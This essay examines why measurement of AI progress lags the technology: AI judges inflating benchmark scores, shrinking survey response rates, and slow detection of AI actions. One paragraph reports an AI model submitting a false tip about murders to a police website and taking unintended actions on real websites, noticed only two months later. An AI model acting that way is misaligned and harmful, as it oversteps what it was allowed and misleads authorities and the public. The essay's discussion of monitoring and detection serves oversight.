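Replacing human judges with AI has inflated scores on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the benchmark and adjusted it until its average score for earlier models matched the human verdicts. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. Judging this work requires opening files in professional software and inspecting them, which AI agents are still bad at. For example, one attractive picture of a bathroom came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

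The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track relative progress in the time between human assessments. It cannot yet replace those assessments, and its error was largest on the newest models, where people most need accurate measurements.

AI has not helped much in inventing new tests. When METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. AI has helped more with checking existing data. It wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which let one blogger audit one of the most widely cited charts in AI.

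### Official surveys

National statistics have become harder to collect during the same years. In Britain, the response rate of the Labour Force Survey fell from about 40% before the pandemic to 17.3% in the third quarter of 2023, and the Office for National Statistics temporarily suspended its usual employment estimates. The response rate of the main household survey behind American unemployment figures fell from around 90% in 2013 to below 70% in 2025.

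The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities in 2025 because it lacked the resources. When a price is missing, its statisticians estimate it from the prices of similar goods in the same area or, if there are none, from a broader category or another area. The second, less precise method produced 35% of the estimated prices in June 2025. That October, a government shutdown halted collection, and the bureau never published a consumer price index for the month. It never published an unemployment rate for October either, because it could not go back and ask people whether they had been looking for work during the survey week.

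AI saves statistical offices a good deal of labour in processing survey responses. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics began using machine learning to code written descriptions of workplace injuries in 2014, and by 2019 software assigned more than 85% of the codes. The bureau estimated that a neural network made 39% fewer errors than its human coders. Automated coding therefore improves accuracy and lowers costs, but it doesn't make employers or households more likely to respond.

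### Delays in noticing what AI has done

Some delays in detection happen because people aren't looking. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam.

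An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 40% during a two-month delay. This delay should be among the easiest to shorten, because a second AI could read a record of the first one's actions the same day. But someone would have to decide in advance which actions to look for, and people would have to investigate the alerts. Investigation has lagged in scientific publishing, where the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles more than twice as fast as the number of retractions.

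One case cannot show whether detection is getting faster. A register of when each incident happened and when somebody noticed it would help, although the average delay would look too short because the register would omit incidents nobody has noticed yet.

### What more computing power can speed up

More computing power makes it cheaper to read documents, code answers, compare records and search images. Trusted labels, expert judgements and interviews depend mainly on human time. Air monitors and blood tests have to be built, installed and maintained, and the effects of a 20-year policy take 20 years to observe.

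Most measurements combine these parts, and the parts that improve slowly limit how fast the whole can improve. Suppose an evaluation costs $100, of which $60 is for processing data and $40 is for collecting ground truth. If AI makes the processing ten times cheaper, the evaluation costs $46. Even if the processing becomes free, it costs $40, so the same budget buys at most two and a half times as many evaluations. That gain happens only once, while AI's time horizon grows by more than that every year. Measurement can keep growing only if AI also reduces the amount of ground truth each evaluation needs, as it did when machine-coded interviews made 500 hand-coded answers as informative as 870.

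However, measurement does not have to grow as fast as the work being measured. If about 10% of AI's work is faulty, 1,000 random checks are enough to estimate that rate to within 2 percentage points, whether the AI has completed 100,000 tasks or 100 million. Measurement takes more effort when AI moves into new kinds of work that need their own samples, when each check becomes harder, or when the faults that matter are rare.

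People therefore cannot tell from the growth of AI's abilities how much more measurement they need. How fast measurement has grown also depends on what counts as measurement. An index of readings would show very fast growth, since one phone can produce thousands a day, while an index of outcomes recently checked against ground truth could show a decline in countries that have lost their household surveys.
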